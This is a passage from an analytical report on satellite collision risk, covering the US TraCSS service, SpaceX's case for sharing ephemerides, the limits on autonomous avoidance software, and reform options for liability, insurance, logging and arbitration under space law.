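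Agreements between two parties also fail when a third object is involved. Suppose NASA has agreed to keep a satellite on course while a Starlink satellite avoids it, then learns that a piece of debris is about to hit the NASA satellite. NASA has to move its satellite, which leaves the Starlink satellite's plan based on an incorrect ephemeris. The two organisations can probably resolve this by telephone, but an operator with dozens of such agreements might have promised one neighbour to stay on course and another to move within the same few hours. A common rule would avoid that conflict, provided everyone had the same information.

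### The American traffic service

The United States is building a civilian service to supply some of that information. The Commerce Department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) is meant to replace the military as the source of collision warnings for civil and commercial operators. SatNews reported that an executive order of 18 December 2025 confirmed the transfer. According to Oktenli, the system had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites in August 2026, plus accounts for ten national governments.

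At least about half of the satellites in the pilot must be Starlinks, because fewer than 6,000 active satellites belong to anyone other than SpaceX.

Funding is a bigger problem for TraCSS than recruitment. In 2025 the White House proposed cancelling the system and cutting the budget of the Office of Space Commerce, which runs it, from $65 million to $10 million. TraCSS survived, but it was still in pilot mode in August 2026 because of budget "uncertainty", according to Jewett (2026), in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*.

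Basic warnings are to stay free, but SatNews reported that the executive order would still allow charges for premium services such as more precise ephemerides. An executive at Slingshot Aerospace, which sells tracking services, argued that operators in other kinds of transport pay for safety. The comparison is partly persuasive, but a satellite that manoeuvres using poor data also endangers others nearby, and fees could discourage small operators from buying good data.

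The EU is also preparing a coordination platform, and its space agency, EUSPA, has put the development out to tender (*Space Traffic Coordination Platform (STCP)*). If the European and American services do not exchange data promptly, two operators could receive different advice about the same conjunction.

### SpaceX's case for sharing ephemerides

In October 2026 SpaceX argued that a lack of shared data was the main danger in low orbit (SatNews, *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard*, 2026). WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) gives the company's figures. Over six months, Starlink satellites had about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, or about 900 a day. Starlink met some 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their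 operators shared flight paths.

Four hours is very little time because the US military screens operators' ephemerides every eight hours, so a satellite can change course and encounter a Starlink satellite before the next screening begins. SpaceX publishes its own updates every hour and says its onboard sensors cannot replace advance notice from other operators.

The case for sharing data is strong, but SpaceX has not quite shown that secrecy is the main hazard. The published figures do not include a definition of a close approach, so many of the 164,000 may have been harmless. In its July report to the FCC, SpaceX blamed only two of its 22 failed avoidance attempts on other operators' ephemerides. Missing data may still cause dangers that nobody notices. SpaceX also has an interest in the argument, which draws attention to other companies' behaviour and away from the size of SpaceX's own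 fleet.

Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive in charge of Starlink, made the same appeal at a congress in Turkey and showed a chart of organisations that were withholding data. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, reports that Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, though the chart also included some American, European and Japanese ones. The problem will grow if SpaceSail, the company behind Thousand Sails, carries out its plan to launch more than 10,000 satellites.

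Chinese operators have given no official reason for withholding data, but Sayers suspects political tension and trade rivalry. The best-known services belong to the US military and SpaceX, so a Chinese company that used them would be sending its plans to a strategic or commercial rival. Since 2011, American law has also barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. Some safety messages still get through, as in the October 2025 exchange between China's space agency and NASA, but Sayers notes that neither side shared more than it had to.

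China has published its space station's orbit daily since 2022, so it is willing to share data when the benefit is clear. A neutral exchange that let operators share a satellite's path without disclosing its mission might attract more of them than another American service.

### How much should a program decide alone?

Even with good data, someone has to decide what the software may do without approval. Oktenli proposed in September 2026 that operators separate evidence, decision and authority. The evidence is the estimate of the objects' positions and its uncertainty. The decision compares the possible responses and their drawbacks. Authority determines which manoeuvres the software may start by itself and who can veto them. A system that moves whenever the probability of collision crosses a threshold reduces all three to one number.

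His main principle is that a machine's authority should narrow as its data get worse. With fresh, consistent tracking, software could make small, reversible corrections within preset limits. If the ephemeris were old, the models gave conflicting results or nobody knew whether the other satellite could manoeuvre, the software would lose permission for larger moves. It could still request new observations or carry out the safest response that people had already authorised. He adds that warnings should include the age and source of their data, and that operators should record who has accepted the duty to move and when that arrangement expires.

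Fixed thresholds can leave a satellite on course merely because the tracking is poor. A program that treated poor data as a warning would address this weakness by requesting better tracking or alerting an engineer.

The danger is that the satellite waits for an engineer who does not answer. Let r be the risk of collision if nobody acts, a the risk after an automatic manoeuvre, h the risk after one chosen by a person, and q the chance that the person responds too late. Waiting for approval is safer only if

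q·r + (1 − q)·h < a

Suppose the collision risk is 1 in 1,000 if nobody acts, 1 in 20,000 after an automatic manoeuvre, and 1 in 100,000 after a manoeuvre chosen by a person. Waiting for a person is then safer only if q, the probability that they fail to act, is below about 4%. Given SpaceX's paging failure in 2019, a small company could plausibly exceed that rate outside working hours.

Oktenli insists that a machine should not gain wider discretion just because time is running out. This rule works only if people have authorised a fallback beforehand. An operator could specify, for example, that if nobody has responded six hours before closest approach, the satellite makes a small manoeuvre that the screening service has already checked. Choosing a safe fallback is much harder when the other satellite may also move without warning, which is another reason to share ephemerides.

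Written limits would also help after an accident. An investigator could compare what the software did with what people had allowed it to do, without first having to understand how it reached its decision.

### How a voluntary guideline becomes evidence

A claims commission could use a voluntary guideline, like an FCC rule, as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. The obligation to pay for damage caused by fault has existed since 1972, which would answer a defendant's objection that the UN guidelines create no new obligations.

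Suppose State A's satellite changes course, its operator never screens the new path, and the satellite hits one from State B. B could show that A's government accepted Guideline B.4 in 2019, that the US military offers such screening free of charge, and that most large operators use it. A would have to explain why its operator skipped a cheap precaution that its own government had endorsed. B's case would be stronger if the operator had also signed an industry code with the same advice.

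International courts have given some weight to non-binding documents. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Argentina and Uruguay had to take UN environmental guidelines into account, but a treaty between them referred to such guidelines. The Outer Space Treaty has no similar clause. The 2011 seabed opinion helps a claimant more, because the judges accepted that the care expected of a State can become stricter as knowledge improves. A practice that was optional in 2019 may therefore become part of ordinary care once most operators have adopted it.

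B would have more trouble proving that A's operator chose a careless threshold, because the UN guidelines do not set one and operators' own thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds. An operator that moved its satellite at the usual collision probability of 1 in 10,000 could point to common practice, at least when the other satellite had no crew.

Following common practice is not always a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tug companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. The judgment does not bind a claims commission, but the same reasoning could apply to an operator that never tested its avoidance software against other self-steering satellites, even if none of its competitors had.

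## Proposals to change who bears the loss

Clearer traffic rules help a victim only if the victim can prove that an operator broke them. Other reforms would change who must prove what, who must pay, or where the money comes from. Some need a new treaty, while a regulator could adopt others as licence conditions.

### Absolute liability in orbit

One proposal would make the launching State of a self-steering craft pay for any damage the craft did to another spacecraft, without proof of fault, as the State already must for damage on the ground. To adopt this rule, States would have to amend Article III of the Liability Convention or agree a separate protocol. According to an account by Herbert Reis that Li quotes, the Convention's negotiators recognised that a further treaty on damage in space might become desirable once people were there often and in large numbers.

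The fullest argument for the change comes from shipping. Carey suggests that strict liability may be the logical rule for collisions involving ships that navigate without human control, though she expects difficulties. She draws on the maritime lawyer Bariş Soyer, who argues that dividing fault among the makers of complex software would be slow and expensive, and almost impossible if a self-learning system did something its designer never intended. Both points apply to satellites. Soyer also thinks the public would accept autonomous ships more readily if compensation were certain, but public acceptance matters less in orbit, where the usual victim is another satellite operator.

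Nicholas Healy, a maritime lawyer whom Carey quotes, explained in 1976 why strict liability works badly when both vessels are at fault. Each would owe the other's whole loss, so a fishing boat that was 20% to blame might have to pay for heavy damage to a supertanker. In the earlier satellite example, State A would owe $100 million for State B's satellite, and B would owe $40 million for A's. A would therefore bear $100 million of the $140 million total loss, even if B's operator had caused nearly all of it.

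Supporters of absolute liability could answer that a tribunal should reduce each claim by the claimant's own contribution to the collision. The tribunal would then have to compare how the two operators behaved, which would bring back much of the inquiry into fault. Absolute liability makes more sense when a self-steering satellite hits one that has no thrusters.

Guaranteed compensation can encourage bad behaviour. The Rôles d'Oléron, a sea code from about 1150, split the damage equally between a moving ship and the anchored ship it struck if the crew swore that the collision was not deliberate. The stated reason was that owners might otherwise put decayed old ships in the way of better ones. The owner of an ageing satellite might similarly be tempted to leave it in a busy orbit if tribunals valued old satellites generously.

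### A presumption of fault

A milder reform would presume that the operator of a self-steering satellite was at fault unless its State proved that the operator had taken reasonable care. The Convention does not assign the burden of proof, so States could try to adopt the presumption through an agreed interpretation. A State that opposed the presumption would reply that a claimant who alleges fault normally has to prove it.

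Shipping law once had a presumption of this kind. As Carey recounts, a British Act of 1862 treated a ship that broke a collision rule as at fault unless circumstances made the breach necessary. Maritime States abolished such presumptions in a 1910 convention, partly because ships had lost cases over breaches that did not cause the collision. A version for satellites could avoid this by letting the operator show that its conduct did not cause the collision.

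Other areas of law already use presumptions against defendants. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline pays for a passenger's injuries up to a fixed amount without proof of fault. Above that amount, it is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A similar rule would suit satellites well, because an operator could avoid the presumption by producing its logs.

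The main difficulty is that an honest operator may have lost its logs in the collision. Even then, it has better access to its own software than the victim does.

### One operator under three rules

To see how these rules affect an operator's choices, suppose an operator has a 1% chance each year of causing a collision that does $100 million of damage to others, an expected loss of $1 million a year. Better avoidance software costs $0.4 million a year and halves the chance. It is worth buying because it prevents $0.5 million of expected damage a year. Assume that having the software proves due care, and that the operator eventually pays whatever compensation it owes.

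Suppose that under the present rule victims can prove fault in one case in ten. The operator then expects to pay $0.1 million a year without the software and nothing with it, so it does not spend $0.4 million to buy it. If a presumption of fault holds in 60% of cases against an operator without the software, buying it saves $0.6 million. Under absolute liability, buying it cuts the expected bill from $1 million to $0.5 million. The operator buys the software under either of these rules.

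| Rule | Does the operator buy? | Operator's yearly cost | Victims' uncompensated loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, proved in 10% of cases | No | $0.1m in compensation | $0.9m | $1.0m |
| Presumption, holding in 60% | Yes | $0.4m for software | $0.5m | $0.9m |
| Absolute liability | Yes | $0.4m for software and $0.5m in compensation | None | $0.9m |

Even with the software, $0.5 million of expected loss remains. Victims bear this loss under the presumption, because the operator can prove due care, while the operator bears it under absolute liability. Victims would also bear all of it under the present rule if the operator bought the software. In this example, the presumption therefore prevents as many accidents as absolute liability but leaves victims much worse off.

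The operator buys the software whenever it expects to lose more than 40% of cases without it. Better evidence might therefore be enough to make it buy, with no change to the treaty. If compulsory logs let victims prove fault in half of all cases, the operator would buy the software under the present rule.

A presumption can also encourage too much spending. At $0.55 million, the software would cost more than the damage it prevented, but the operator would still buy it to avoid $0.6 million in claims. Absolute liability does not have this effect, and it also makes the operator pay for the accidents that precautions don't prevent as its fleet grows. Under a presumption, an operator that can always prove due care may keep adding satellites without paying for the extra collisions.

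All of this depends on the operator itself paying. If national law capped what the operator owed its government at $60 million, a little below Britain's usual limit of €60 million, the software would save the operator only $0.3 million under absolute liability, so the operator would not buy it. In the United States, where no federal statute expressly requires reimbursement for a collision in orbit, a stricter treaty might leave an operator's incentives unchanged and leave taxpayers to pay.

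### What carries over from ships, aircraft and nuclear plants

Other industries generally reserve strict liability for harm to outsiders. The owner of an oil tanker must pay for pollution even without proof of fault, but when two ships collide, their owners divide the losses according to fault. The 1952 Rome Convention makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground but does not cover damage to other aircraft in flight. The Liability Convention similarly makes launching states strictly liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but liable for damage to other states' spacecraft in orbit only if they are at fault.

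Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accidents without proof of fault and has to carry insurance, usually up to a limit. Victims claim from the operator even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. This rule would also suit spacecraft, because the owner of a damaged satellite would not have to work out whether the operator, a contractor or a software company had made the mistake. However, a careless supplier may pay nothing unless its contract lets the operator recover the money.

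The comparison fails when both parties run automated craft. A family living near a reactor can do almost nothing to prevent an accident, but a satellite operator can share its ephemeris, keep its contact details current and test its software against other self-steering satellites. Suppose the victim's operator could halve the remaining $0.5 million of expected loss by spending $0.1 million a year on better ephemerides. Under plain absolute liability, the operator would be fully compensated either way, so it would have no financial reason to spend the money. Under the presumption, it would bear that loss itself, so spending $0.1 million would save it $0.25 million.

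A presumption therefore works better for a collision between two self-steering satellites, while absolute liability suits a collision with a craft that cannot move. Neither can replace a rule on who gives way. Ships have had such rules since the nineteenth century, and a court can start by asking which ship broke them.

### New definitions and standards

Li would amend the Liability Convention in three places. He would widen "launching State" to include States that procure or control the AI running a space object, and then private companies. This would help a victim whose satellite was wrecked by software from a country that took no part in the launch.

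Li answers the possible objection that treaties bind States, not companies, by arguing that international law increasingly places duties on companies. Li's example is the law of the sea, which forbids companies to claim parts of the deep seabed, but this is a weak precedent for making them pay damages. The oil and nuclear conventions are better precedents, because in them States agreed to make private owners and operators liable under national law.

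The wider definition could also harm some victims. Li warns that the Convention's exclusion of a launching State's own nationals will apply more often as more States take part in each mission. If supplying avoidance software made the United States a launching State of a foreign satellite, and that satellite hit one owned by an American company, the company might lose its claim under the Convention. To prevent this, an amendment would have to limit the exclusion to claims against the victim's own State.

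For collisions in orbit, Li would keep liability based on fault but add standards of care that depend on how autonomous the system is, with stricter standards where people have little control. One problem is that the level of autonomy can change during a mission. Carey notes that a ship may operate at more than one of the International Maritime Organization's four degrees of autonomy on a single voyage. In 2021, SpaceX turned off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546 within hours of a request. A tribunal could apply the standard for the system's level of autonomy at the time of the decision, if it had a reliable log.

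Li's remaining change goes in the opposite direction. For damage on the ground or to aircraft, a State would be absolutely liable only if the AI had not been properly certified. If it had been, the victim would have to show a breach of the new standards. Li argues that launches have become safer and information easier to get, and that it may be unfair to hold a State automatically liable for decisions nobody controlled. He would keep the present rule until certification standards exist. Under his proposal, a farmer whose greenhouse was crushed would bear the loss if certified software failed without anyone's fault. That seems more unfair than holding the State liable, since the farmer had no part in choosing the software.

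Legal personhood for machines would add little. A satellite owns nothing, so a victim who won a case against it could collect only if somebody had funded or insured it. The law can put the duty to provide that funding or insurance directly on the operator. *The need for an International rules-based framework for Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Mishra, 2022) distinguishes personhood from "legal presence" for AI in space.

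### Compensation through Article VI

State responsibility under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, one of the solutions Bratu and colleagues examined in 2021, needs no treaty amendment. A victim could use it to claim full reparation from a State that never took part in the launch, such as the home State of a second-hand satellite's new owner, and the Liability Convention's one-year deadline for claims would not apply.

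A defendant would answer that States wrote the Liability Convention specifically for this kind of damage. The victim has a respectable reply in Article XXIII, which leaves other agreements between the parties, including the Outer Space Treaty, unaffected. But the victim would still have to prove a breach, which would take much the same evidence as proving fault. It also could not use a claims commission, and under general law its company may first have to seek a remedy in the defendant's courts. This route is most useful for claims against States that could not otherwise be made to pay.

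### Insurance and a compensation fund

In the essays by Bratu and colleagues, Lulu Makapela calls for national laws that require insurance, so that States do not have to pay their companies' debts. She concedes that the cost could keep out newcomers, especially in developing countries, and suggests that governments share some of the risk or offer financial guarantees.

Compulsory insurance would correct a weakness in absolute liability, which is that a company cannot lose more than it has. In the earlier example, a start-up with only $20 million would save just $0.1 million a year by using the software, so it would not buy it. If it had to insure for the full $100 million, a fair premium would be about $1 million a year without the software and $0.5 million with it, before the insurer's own costs. The start-up would then buy the software, provided the insurer could check that it worked. Under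 the present rule, though, compulsory third-party insurance would mostly protect governments, since victims would still have to prove fault.

Chen and colleagues also discuss insurance that pays when a defined event occurs, before anyone establishes who caused it. Victims would get money quickly, but the careless operator would pay nothing unless the insurer later recovered the cost from it. The space insurance market is also small. Chen and colleagues put premiums at roughly $500 million to $600 million a year, less than the cost of two losses the size of SpainSat NG2.

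A compensation fund could pay when no insurer does, for example when an unidentified fragment destroys a satellite. One model is the international fund for oil pollution, which is financed by companies that receive oil by sea and pays victims when the shipowner's share does not cover their losses. Chen and colleagues propose charging fees for the use of orbits and spectrum. These would fund tracking data and debris removal, but a treaty could direct part of such fees to victims.

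A flat levy raising $100 million a year from about 17,000 active satellites would cost roughly $5,900 per satellite. SpaceX would pay about $66 million. The company could fairly object that its satellites fly low and start avoidance maneuvers at a cautious risk threshold, while the owners of dead satellites in higher orbits would pay nothing. A better levy would vary with altitude and safety record, and the fund could sue careless operators. Chen and colleagues warn that such fees need international coordination, since companies might otherwise move to countries without them.

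### Event logs

Chen and colleagues want standards for forensic evidence, covering how observers tracked the objects before a collision and where the conjunction data came from. An operator would also have to keep the program's inputs, version and settings, the other satellite's latest ephemeris and the command that followed. A regulator could make keeping these records a licence condition. UN vehicle rules already require cars with automated lane-keeping to record when the system is driving.

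The records would be easy to store. At one megabyte for each of the 355,848 avoidance manoeuvres that Starlink made in a year, they would take up about 356 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Decisions to stay on course are far more numerous and can be just as important, but an operator could keep records of only those in which the risk came close to the threshold for manoeuvring.

Companies will object that logs reveal trade secrets, and some satellites also do military work. The operator could keep the log and send a neutral body only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody could reconstruct the log from the fingerprint, but any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. After an accident, a tribunal could request the log and compare it with the fingerprint to check that it had not been altered. Even this modest reform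 could change the operator's decision in the numerical example.

### Binding arbitration

The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, adopted optional rules for space disputes in December 2011. States, international organisations and companies can use them. An arbitral award under the rules is binding, whereas a claims commission usually only makes a recommendation. Courts in most countries will enforce the award under the 1958 New York Convention. A State that agrees to the rules gives up its immunity from the proceedings, but the winner can't seize the State's property unless the State separately and explicitly waives its immunity from seizure.

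The rules also address two problems that a claims commission would face, finding qualified people and handling secret material. The court keeps lists of arbitrators and scientific experts with relevant experience. A tribunal can appoint a confidentiality adviser, who examines secret material and reports on it without showing it to the other side.

Arbitration requires both parties' consent, and an operator that expects to lose has little reason to give it after a collision. A regulator could require consent beforehand as a licence condition, or a traffic-coordination service could include it in its subscriber terms. Subscribers could also agree on a presumption of fault and on which logs to keep, since arbitration alone does not make fault easier to prove.

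Chen and colleagues recommend Hong Kong for such cases because of its experience with marine insurance and arbitration. Most of these researchers work at the University of Hong Kong, and American operators might hesitate to accept the city as a neutral venue for a dispute with a Chinese company.

### Which changes are feasible

Under Article XXV of the Liability Convention, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. The Convention had 100 parties in early 2025, so an amendment would need 51 acceptances, and the States with the largest fleets could still stay out. A protocol needs only a few willing States, and Article XXIII expressly allows agreements that supplement or extend the Convention. Even two States could agree on absolute liability between themselves. Chatzipanagiotis notes that such agreements do not affect other countries'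 rights.

An agreed interpretation could explain what fault means, but it could not create absolute liability, because Article III would still require fault. States have also been wary of agreeing on interpretations. When the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the term "launching State" in 2004, it stated that the resolution was neither an authoritative interpretation nor a proposed amendment.

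| Change | Easiest legal route | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability in orbit | Protocol | States that join |
| Presumption of fault | Agreed interpretation, or a protocol if some States object | States that accept it |
| Wider definition of launching State | Protocol or amendment | States that accept it |
| Compulsory insurance | National law | Operators licensed there |
| Compensation fund | Protocol or industry agreement | Members |
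| Event logs | Licence condition | Licence holders |
| Binding arbitration | Contract or licence condition | Parties that consent |

National measures are the quickest, but Chen and colleagues warn that a rule limited to one country's licensees, such as the FCC's disposal rule, encourages companies to register in countries with looser requirements.

Several authors accept this piecemeal approach. *Navigating AI-lien Terrain* (Graham, Thangavel and Martin, 2024) proposes reforms to clarify how the space treaties apply to AI, together with "bottom-up" regulation. Chatzipanagiotis would keep fault-based liability, add performance-based international safety standards, and leave national law and insurance to fill the gaps in victims' protection. His plan is probably the most realistic of the general proposals, although victims' protection would vary by country.

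### What the UN has done

The UN space committee, COPUOS, and its Legal Subcommittee are the natural place to negotiate a treaty change. In May 2025, the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), an outside expert body, presented the subcommittee with its working group's recommendations on AI, *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024). In June, IISL submitted a paper to the full committee, and the paper went to member States.

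The UN COPUOS Legal Subcommittee did not take up AI as a separate subject. Its *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025) proposes an agenda for 2026 with no separate item on AI or liability, though delegates could raise both under broader headings such as the status of the treaties. One delegation argued that space traffic management could work only under binding agreements that established liability for failing to carry them out. Another wanted a minimum distance between satellites and rules for manoeuvres.

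Twenty-two States, not including the United States, Russia or China, proposed a study group on the legal and policy aspects of space traffic. Some delegations wanted changes, and the subcommittee passed the proposal to the full committee for more discussion. It was still under discussion in April 2026, when Luxembourg supported it, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of the debate. Luxembourg mentioned AI only to say that it backed commercial projects that used the technology.

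By then the UN was short of money. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) shows that the formal session ran for six working days, down from ten the year before, and that most statements were limited to three minutes. None of the listed side events was about AI. IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium Main Points* (2026) reports that, at the accompanying symposium, the growth in satellite numbers raised questions about how to attribute responsibility and liability.

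A smaller project could eventually help claimants by creating a record of what an operator had planned. Since 2025, a working group on the space treaties has been preparing a voluntary template for sharing information about space activities, and it has discussed whether the template could cover notice before a manoeuvre. In April 2026 the group asked for a draft of its final report for the next session, according to a United Nations transcript. However, a form that passes through governments would probably be too slow for a manoeuvre chosen 12 hours ahead.

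The full committee made only modest progress when it met in June 2026, partly because of disagreements over priorities, according to the Secure World Foundation. The committee works by consensus, so any member could block a proposal there to reopen the Liability Convention.
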